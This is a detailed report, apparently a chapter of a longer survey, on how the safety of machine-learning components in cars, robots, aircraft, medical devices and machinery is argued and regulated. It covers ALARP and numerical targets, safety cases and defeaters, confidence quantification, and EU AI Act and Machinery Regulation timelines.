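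French railway engineers use the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. This is sensible when a new signalling system replaces an old one, but it is of little use for a component that reads hand gestures, because no earlier machine did that.

*Positive risk balance* extends the comparison to people. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) explains that a self-driving car has a positive risk balance if it is safer than a human driver, usually measured by death rates. The rule suits learned components better than GAMAB does, because a person has usually done the job before. It can also set a less demanding target than minimum endogenous mortality.

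The comparison is still difficult to set up. Koopman and Wagner warn against simply using a national death rate for a car that drives only in certain conditions, and mention unimpaired drivers as another possible baseline. An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill four car occupants and one cyclist per billion kilometres, and automated cars kill one occupant and two cyclists. Total deaths fall from five to three, but the risk to cyclists doubles. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that a German ethics commission on automated driving discussed how to weigh these different kinds of risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN and EU rules for automated driving both use human performance as their baseline, but leave it unclear how anything beyond net accident statistics would count.

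Developers also need to judge whether the risk is low enough before release, when the car has no accident record. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes estimating the risk of each driving scenario by multiplying how often it occurs, how likely a crash is and how severe the crash would be. The total estimated risk is the sum over all listed scenarios, so it leaves out the risk from any scenario missing from the list.

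### Two claims in one safety case

In 2021, researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, proposed combining ALARP with a fixed numerical limit. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach. In their safety case, the top claim that the component is sufficiently safe rests on two separate claims, that the component meets a numerical target with a stated statistical confidence and that the remaining risk is ALARP. In an article for KAN, Germany's Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization, two team members note that AMLAS, by contrast, doesn't define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system.

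The team's example in 2021 was a mobile robot that carries material around a workplace. A forklift driver who meets someone on foot watches the person's path, eye contact and hand signals, and adjusts speed and distance. To do something similar, the robot needs a learned component that recognises when a person has noticed it and is giving way. The robot can wait if the component misses a real signal, but it may drive into the person if the component detects a signal that nobody gave. The target therefore applies to false detections, which may occur in at most one of N cases. The team assumed that N would come from a positive risk balance, with a human operator as the benchmark, but did not set its value.

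Each phase of the component's life supports one claim or both.

| Phase | Numerical target | ALARP | What it contributes for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes | Yes | Defines the gesture, the places where the robot will work, and N |
| Construction | No | Yes | Trains the model, using measures that reduce false detections at reasonable cost |
| Analysis | No | Yes | Examines the model's errors to find improvements |
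| Testing | Yes | No | Measures the false detection rate on unseen, representative data |
| Operation | Yes | Yes | Detects use outside the specified conditions; flags uncertain results and collects data for improvements |

During construction and analysis, the team sees little point in fixed pass marks, such as a minimum number of training rounds. Developers instead track what each activity achieves and stop when more effort yields little improvement. For example, a random search for better training settings should continue as long as the model keeps improving by a reasonable amount. These results do not show that the robot meets its target, because the developers are still fitting the model to the data.

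Testing doesn't support the ALARP claim because its purpose is to measure the finished model, not to improve it. In practice, developers will often return to construction after a failed test, and they will then need new test data.

Neither claim is enough by itself. The team cites a state-of-the-art sign recogniser that might misread 1 stop sign in 200. A car that passed ten stop signs a day would misread one about every 20 days. Even if no developer could reasonably do better, the recogniser would be too dangerous to control a car on its own.

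A component can also meet its target when its developers could still easily improve it. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning about a risk so small that people had always accepted it without one. Even an unreliable warning would be better than none, so the target can be lenient. Suppose the target allows the warning to fail 1 time in 50, the model fails 1 time in 60, and an afternoon of retraining would reduce that to 1 in 300. ALARP gives the developers a reason to retrain the model even though it already meets the target.

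The developers must spend enough to meet the stricter claim. If meeting the target costs more than is reasonably practicable, they must still pay for it or abandon the product. The team does not decide whether such a product is worth pursuing.

### Adding run-time evidence to the target

The 2022 extension deals with the numerical target. Kläs and colleagues found that safety cases usually supported such targets with test results alone and discussed monitors, unsuitable use and labelling errors only qualitatively. Leaving these factors out of the numbers can make a component look safer than it is, or rule out one that a good monitor would make acceptable.

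They put these factors into a single inequality. Let f be the upper confidence limit on the model's failure rate in tests, s the probability that the component is used outside its specified conditions, d the share of failures that a monitor flags, and g the share of out-of-scope uses that the system detects. Then

P(failure without a warning) ≤ f · (1 − s − d) + s · (1 − g)

In the invented example, a component recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The probability that it misses a sign without warning must be at most 0.002, and the developers want 99.99 per cent confidence that this limit is met. A miss rate of 0.002 would produce about 200 misses in 100,000 images of stop signs. To reach the required confidence, the developers must find fewer than 149 misses in that many images.

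Some cars will leave Germany, and the design of stop signs may change, so the component will sometimes be used outside its intended scope. Kläs and colleagues put the probability of such use at 0.0005 and assume the component fails every time, because nobody can test it representatively on everything outside its scope. These assumed failures take up a quarter of the permitted failures.

In the example, the monitor flags 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5 per cent, with a lower confidence limit of about 30 per cent. A satellite receiver can also detect out-of-scope uses that happen abroad. If half of all out-of-scope uses happen abroad and the receiver detects 99 per cent of those, then g, the proportion of out-of-scope uses detected, is 0.495.

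Finally, the test labels may be wrong. Kläs and colleagues pessimistically assume that every wrong label hides a failure, so they subtract the labelling error rate from the permitted value of f.

| Factors included | Highest permitted f, perfect labels | Highest permitted f, 1 label in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Testing and out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
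| The same, with the monitor | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| The same, with the monitor and satellite receiver | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

One wrong label in 1,000 cuts the permitted number of misses in the simplest case from 148 to 63. With two wrong labels in 1,000, the developers couldn't meet the target by testing alone, even if they found no misses. Paying for better labels might then do more for the safety case than improving the model.

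The example's figures are not quite consistent. A test with 200 misses in 100,000 images gives an upper limit of about 0.0026, which is slightly too high even for the least strict row of the table. The overall confidence is also below 99.99 per cent, because either f or d could be wrong and s comes largely from expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues ask experts to be suitably pessimistic, but nobody can check whether an estimate about future road signs deserves 99.99 per cent confidence.

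Kläs and colleagues are more cautious about learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Because developers can't measure how much such a detector catches, they recommend using it as a last line of defence and not counting it in the calculation. That seems right, given how differently SMIRK's monitor treated the businesswoman and the construction worker.

### Thin evidence for both claims

The Fraunhofer team anticipated objections to both claims. Critics of the ALARP claim can say that too little is known about how well individual safety measures work and which combinations are best. For example, nobody has shown what level of neuron coverage is sufficient for a particular application. Developers who leave out a measure therefore can't easily show that its cost would have far outweighed its benefit. Critics of the numerical target can say that little practical experience or empirical evidence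 supports it.

In reply, the team proposes collecting data from products in use and watching what competitors achieve. Standards bodies could then turn the results into better guidance. This should work well for frequent events. If a fleet of robots meets 1,000 people a day and falsely detects a signal once in 10,000 encounters, the operator will see an error about every ten days. But as with Waymo's mileage, the data provide little information about deaths and come too late for the people who meet the first robots. It may also be unclear which measure helped, because developers often change several things at once.

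The team also doubts that following the methods in conventional software standards always makes the risk ALARP, and calls for evidence of how effective those methods are. Reviewing such an argument takes more expertise than working through a checklist, and the assessor can't disclaim responsibility for the system's safety by saying that the job was only to check compliance.

### Weak points in the argument

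Even when there is good evidence for both claims, the reasoning that connects the evidence to them may be faulty. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, look for faults in the context, the evidence and the inferences. The context is the set of assumptions about where and how the component will work. They also ask whether the evidence is trustworthy and relevant, and whether the inferences hold, meaning that the supporting claims, if true, would establish the main one.

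Burton and Herd apply this to a network that recognises pedestrians. Its safety case must include the claim that the developers have defined the possible inputs well enough, but the evidence for this is weak because nobody can fully define a pedestrian. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, or restricting where it operates. The developers also infer that the network is safe from measurable properties, such as robustness to sensor noise. That inference fails if the network misses pedestrians for some other reason. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs has a problem of context, because the developers must first define which inputs are familiar.

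Burton and Herd grade these doubts on a four-level scale by the economist Sheila Dow. From lowest to highest, the levels are chance variation in the world, limited confidence in a measured probability, doubt about whether the evidence is complete, and ignorance of how the situation works at all. Statistics can deal with the lower two. A robustness test may therefore have a very narrow confidence interval even though nobody knows whether robustness has much to do with missed pedestrians. Burton had already argued in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) that a measured failure rate will typically not be enough, and that developers also need evidence about what causes errors and how well run-time measures intercept them.

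Burton and Herd think a convincing safety argument may be possible for a well-understood system in an uncertain environment, or for an opaque network with a simple, well-defined task. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider one inconceivable with the methods available in 2023. They advise developers to start with tight restrictions and relax them as observations accumulate.

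Waymo's low injury rates fit that advice, since its cars drive in selected cities, but the rates don't show that anyone could have made a convincing argument before release.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and may overlook evidence against it. To counter this, Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires developers to search for *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might not hold, and to record how they dealt with each one. Developers can also write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe.

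Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of defeater in their safety case templates for autonomous systems with learned components. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt it. Take the claim that SMIRK identifies pedestrians regardless of their appearance. SMIRK missed the construction worker many times, which is a rebutting defeater. The verification images showed only three characters, which is an undercutting defeater because even perfect results would reveal little about other people.

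The developers can refute a defeater, change the system or the claim, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the most capable general-purpose AI models, explains that the affected claim counts as unsupported until they do one of these. Every claim above it, up to the claim that the system is safe, also counts as unsupported. One open question about the labels can therefore leave the overall safety claim unsupported.

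This strictness is useful, but developers can get around it by accepting a serious doubt too readily. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends recording the reasons for dismissing a defeater, so that reviewers can check them. Assurance 2.0 aims for a case that no credible new information would overturn. Nobody can confirm that the case for a pedestrian detector meets this aim, because the search for defeaters finds only those that someone thinks of. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, also see continuing weaknesses in how the method handles residual doubts and measures confidence.

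### Can confidence be a number?

Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety case. An assessor using a Bayesian network gives each basic claim a probability and uses these to calculate the probability of the claims they support. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) also describes Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps ignorance separate from disbelief. An assessor might assign 0.7 to belief in a claim and 0.1 to disbelief, and leave the remaining 0.2 unassigned for lack of knowledge.

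A simpler method counts defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that the result, called a *Baconian probability*, is written x|y, where x is the number of resolved defeaters and y is the total. A score of 8|10 means that two defeaters are unresolved, but it doesn't distinguish minor gaps in the paperwork from a failure to detect children.

Confidence in a safety case can depend heavily on how the assessor combines judgements about its claims. Suppose a case needs 50 claims to be true, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure of each. If the case is as strong as its weakest claim, confidence is 99 per cent. If the claims are independent, it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. If at most one claim can be false, it is 50 per cent. Choosing between these figures requires knowing how the doubts about the claims are related, which is usually unclear.

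Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed 12 methods for quantifying confidence and concluded that the methods need further validation. Burton and Herd object that such methods depend on reliable confidence values for the parts of the argument, but those values are themselves uncertain and subjective. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate the numbers to give an illusion of rigour. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) note that the extra effort these methods require discourages practitioners. They estimate that a newer method called Certus takes less effort on average than Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory, although it requires the most complex decisions in the worst case.

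Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic, and expect assessors in many situations to judge qualitatively whether the remaining doubts are significant. Qualitative judgement seems the sounder basis for approving a system, but a rough number can still show where more work would help. Suppose the developers of the stop-sign component are 95 per cent sure that their test images represent German roads, and that the tests are worthless if the images don't. If the developers treat statistical confidence as a degree of belief, a test at 95 per cent confidence makes them about 90 per cent sure that the component meets its target. Raising the test's confidence to 99.99 per cent takes about three times as many images and makes them about 95 per cent sure. More images from the same source can't make them more than 95 per cent sure, but checking where the images came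 from might.

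## What regulators require in different sectors

Developers have to convince whoever can keep their product off the market. In aviation and nuclear power, that is a government regulator. For many products in the European Union, it is a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has authorised to assess products under a particular law. Some manufacturers assess their own products.

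| Sector | What the developer must show | How far risk must fall | Who judges | Is there a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large aeroplanes | Each type of failure is rare enough, and development was rigorous enough | No single failure may cause a catastrophe | Aviation authority | Yes |
| Road vehicles | No unreasonable risk | Until the remaining risk is reasonable | Approval authority in Europe, the manufacturer in the United States | Only an indicative one, in EU law |
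| Medical devices | The benefits outweigh the remaining risks | As far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk | Notified body in the EU, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States | No, the manufacturer sets its own criteria |
| Nuclear sites in Britain | A safety case | ALARP | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Yes, alongside ALARP |
| Machinery in the EU | The essential health and safety requirements | As far as possible by design, then by guards, then by warnings | Notified body or manufacturer | No |

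### Aviation

European rules for large aeroplanes limit the probability of a failure according to the severity of its worst effect. Each severity class also has a usual development assurance level.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
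| Minor | 1 in 1,000, as a reference value | D |

Aviation rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Suppose a manufacturer could prove that a learned component gives a dangerous output only once in ten billion hours. If that output alone could crash the aircraft, and the authority treated it as a single failure, the design would still need another safeguard. The rules therefore require risk reduction even when the compliance evidence is excellent.

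The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In it, EASA asks for evidence about the data and the training, similar to the evidence used in AMLAS. It also suggests supervising the model while it operates, to address risk that remains because developers can't explain the model well enough. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI and invited comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply those rules to particular areas of aviation.

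### Road vehicles

The car industry's safety standards aim for the absence of *unreasonable risk*, meaning risk that society would consider unacceptable in the circumstances. American vehicle safety law also uses the term, but neither the standards nor the law defines it with a number.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Academies note that the Federal Aviation Administration generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it is sold. For automated lane keeping, UN Regulation 157 prescribes scenarios that the vehicle must pass, which the National Academies compare to a driving test. They add that test tracks can't cover enough conditions by themselves, so developers also need accurate simulations.

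The newest UN text covers automated driving in general. A working party approved it in January 2026 and sent it on for adoption. It requires the manufacturer to produce a safety case and report on the vehicle's performance in use. Assessors also test the vehicle and audit how the manufacturer manages safety.

A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closest to setting a numerical limit. It suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the risk is reasonable compared with similar transport. At 30 miles an hour, the American death rate quoted earlier is about one death per 3 million hours, so the suggested limit is roughly three times as strict. A fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence, from driving alone, that it meets the limit. At the same speed, that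 is 900 million miles, more than three times what Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. No manufacturer could do this before release, so manufacturers have to rely mostly on other evidence.

### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to try safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and finally information and training for users. Manufacturers decide what level of risk is acceptable under the standard. EU law prescribes a similar order and requires them to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Risk reduction is therefore judged by its effect on patients, whereas ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) takes cost into account. Most diagnostic software in the EU needs an assessment by a notified body.

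Many imaging models only advise a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies consider this arrangement generally inconsistent with the usual approach to safety-critical systems, in which developers show before release that the system is safe without human intervention.

A manufacturer that retrains a model after approval may need a new FDA review. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve certain changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Nonbinding FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will develop and test them.

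For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain a chest-scan model for new scanners if the new version finds at least 95 per cent of the tumours in a fresh set of images. Only a version that passes this test can go to hospitals without another application. The FDA makes its judgement once, when it accepts the pass mark and the test method, and the manufacturer supplies the compliance evidence later. The plan should also limit how often the manufacturer can reuse the same test images, so that a version doesn't pass by luck.

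### Nuclear sites in Britain

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Nuclear operators must produce safety cases, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses. ONR also publishes numerical targets, and those for members of the public match the general ALARP limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. An operator that meets the stricter figure must still take any further reasonably practicable measures.

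For safety systems that rely on complex software, ONR expects evidence that the software was produced to an excellent standard, as well as independent checks that build confidence in the result. In 2024 it said that its existing rules, which set goals and leave the methods to operators, can cover AI. That September, ONR and the Canadian and American nuclear regulators jointly published principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators advise developers to build on existing nuclear engineering practice, and to consider how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI system acts. The principles are advisory and set no failure rate for a learned component.

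### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes its main safety duties on *high-risk* systems. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) explain in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that a safety component is high-risk if the law on the product also requires a third-party assessment.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life by identifying known and foreseeable risks, taking measures against them, and judging the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it chooses beforehand. For a pedestrian detector, the Act doesn't specify whether the pass mark should be 93 per cent or 99.99 per cent.

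Providers can also rely on *presumed conformity*. European standards bodies write standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission can list them in the EU's Official Journal as *harmonised standards*. If a provider follows a listed standard, authorities presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses not to must show compliance another way.

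This presumption concerns the legal requirements rather than safety itself. Wolny and colleagues object that neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation explains why a system that meets its requirements would be safe. They add that the Commission's requests don't state how detailed the standards must be. A standard that only tells providers to choose suitable thresholds would leave the hardest decision to them.

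The standards are also late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how these bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

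Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, and AI systems that are themselves such products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

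According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards appear. Manufacturers may therefore have to comply before they can rely on presumed conformity.

A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a product before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This raises the question of whether retraining a learned component is a significant change. Retraining can change the behaviour of the whole model, but if every retraining counted, a manufacturer might put off correcting a known weakness to avoid the new duties.

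Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the AI Act's rules for such products apply, so these bodies will need a separate designation under the Act by then.

The AI Act applies directly to some products, including medical devices, lifts and toys, although by August 2027 the Commission has to specify where equally protective product rules can limit the Act's duties. It applies to others, including aircraft and road vehicles, only through their own sector's rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists seven articles of the aviation regulation that now require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. EASA and national aviation authorities keep their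 existing roles.

### Machinery between two laws

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers need a notified body for safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. For example, a manufacturer would need one for a circular saw with a camera that stops the blade when a hand comes too close, if the camera's model keeps learning while in use.

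The legal position is less clear for models that stop learning before sale. Wolny and colleagues read the regulation as excluding them from this category. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) treats it as covering machine-learning safety components more generally, and points out that neither law defines "self-evolving". The difference matters because most of the components described so far stop learning before use.

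Even a fixed model may need assessment by a notified body if no harmonised standard covers the product. Wolny and colleagues conclude that whether the same camera counts as high-risk under the AI Act could depend on how quickly a standards committee finishes its work.

A notified body can examine a sample of the product type, examine each unit, or assess the manufacturer's quality system. The quality-system assessment relies heavily on process evidence. Locherer and colleagues cite concerns that too few notified bodies may be able to assess AI-based safety components.

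The 2026 amendment added machinery to the products that the AI Act covers only through sector rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation therefore becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must add requirements to it that match the AI Act's, including those on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping and incident reporting, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

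Social Europe's commentary *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the move leaves workers with too little protection in the meantime. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record from which anyone could find out why. The commentary also argues that standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

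The forklift example shows what AI-specific rules should achieve, but the move to the Machinery Regulation doesn't seem to create the gap. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for such components, so those duties would not have applied before August 2028 anyway. From January 2027, manufacturers also have to consider foreseeable risks from AI under the Machinery Regulation's general requirements. The move will weaken protection if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements.

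Social Europe also warns that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. Under the text now in the Official Journal, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exclude systems that solely assist users or improve convenience. A forklift maker probably couldn't exclude its brake by describing it as driver assistance, because the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people.

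### Who should choose the pass mark?

Levy and Perl criticise the main general frameworks for AI: the AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. All three call for safety measures in proportion to risk, but none gives an acceptable failure rate or a method for checking it. Levy and Perl argue that developers therefore submit records of procedures, which contain no claim about the system that a test could disprove.

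Under one proposal, a public authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, before anyone tests the system. The authority would also define the range of input changes, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must withstand. The developer would then use RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability, and would receive a certificate only if this limit was no higher than δ. After an update, the developer would repeat the test against the same values.

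Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit. Society accepts that some people will die in traffic even when drivers obey the limit, because it also values mobility. Levy and Perl want δ to be chosen just as publicly, so that the people it affects can contest the choice.

The authority could divide δ among different conditions by requiring

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

where εᵢ is a condition and ωᵢ is how often it occurs. In this invented example, an emergency brake may miss at most 1 pedestrian in a million.

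| Condition | How often it occurs | Failure probability when it occurs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% of encounters | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| Scratched lens | 1% of encounters | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 10 million |
| Sensor noise | All encounters | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| **Total** | | | **8 in 10 million** |

The brake passes, but if 1 pedestrian in 10,000 carried something that hid their outline, and the camera always missed them, those misses alone would be 100 times the limit. Levy and Perl accept that a system could be certified against a flawed measure if the range of conditions is badly chosen. Their certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside that range, which need a runtime monitor.

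The RoMA proposal seems right that someone other than the developer should choose the pass mark. An assessor of SMIRK would have had no official figure to compare with its 93 per cent limit. An authority could set the pass mark without requiring RoMA, and accept any sound statistical method. The authority would need to set different values for different uses, since no single failure rate could suit both a recruitment tool and an emergency brake. Aviation shows that authorities can set such values, but they may choose one, such as 1 in a billion, that no practical number of tests can confirm for a learned component.

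### The case for a structured argument

Wolny and colleagues favour safety cases because laws and standards don't explain why a product that meets their requirements is safe. A safety case has to include that reasoning and its assumptions, so an assessor can challenge them. It also has to address whether the test images represent the places where people will use the machine, which an assessor can't determine from a test result below δ.

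Locherer and colleagues want arguments that a notified body can check without testing the whole system again. Developers would turn each safety requirement into a measurable claim about the model and make sure assessors can examine each claim and its evidence separately. After release, a *safety performance indicator* would show whether a claim still holds. For example, the developers of a person detector might investigate when it misses someone in five successive images. Detecting such misses requires a second source of information, as Yang and Wang's monitor does.

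Claims about a learned component may be difficult to check separately. Wolny and colleagues cite the Fraunhofer team's objection that AMLAS divides the claim that a component is "sufficiently safe" into smaller claims, such as that the training data is sufficient and the model is sufficiently correct. How much data is sufficient depends on how correct the model has to be, so an assessor can't settle one claim without the other.

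Wolny and colleagues see a consensus among researchers that safety cases are the best available approach for AI, but they acknowledge that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. Researchers disagree about how to structure them, and Wolny and colleagues knew of no detailed example for AI in machinery. Some car standards, such as ISO/PAS 8800, make the safety case central, but the main machinery standards don't include one. A manufacturer that follows all the available guidance still can't be sure that a notified body will accept its argument.

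A structured argument also needs a target failure rate, and without an official one the developer will choose it. But a target wouldn't have revealed SMIRK's problem with the construction worker. Regulators could reasonably set the acceptable failure rate and require a safety case to justify everything that rate doesn't cover.

### What the National Academies found

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current machine-learning components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems. Their main reason is that training favours common cases over rare ones, so consistent performance isn't guaranteed in all operating conditions. They recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios and verifying accuracy in each, with stricter limits where an error would do more harm.

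They also found that government guidance on AI can't by itself meet the needs of safety-critical systems. They call for new standards, rules and test methods, and want general AI standards to fit with those for each sector. In their view, regulators should rely less on investigating accidents, and manufacturers should have to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use.

This is hard to reconcile with their finding that nobody can fully check a detector of unfamiliar inputs before release. Limited, supervised use can provide some of the missing evidence before broad use.

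The National Academies want evidence collection to continue after that. Manufacturers would report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body that analyses the causes, and regulators would enforce upgrades that remove those causes. Near misses are especially useful because they are far more common than deaths, so reports can reveal a dangerous weakness before it kills anyone. Experts would update and randomise the official test scenarios so that developers couldn't tune a system to a fixed list.
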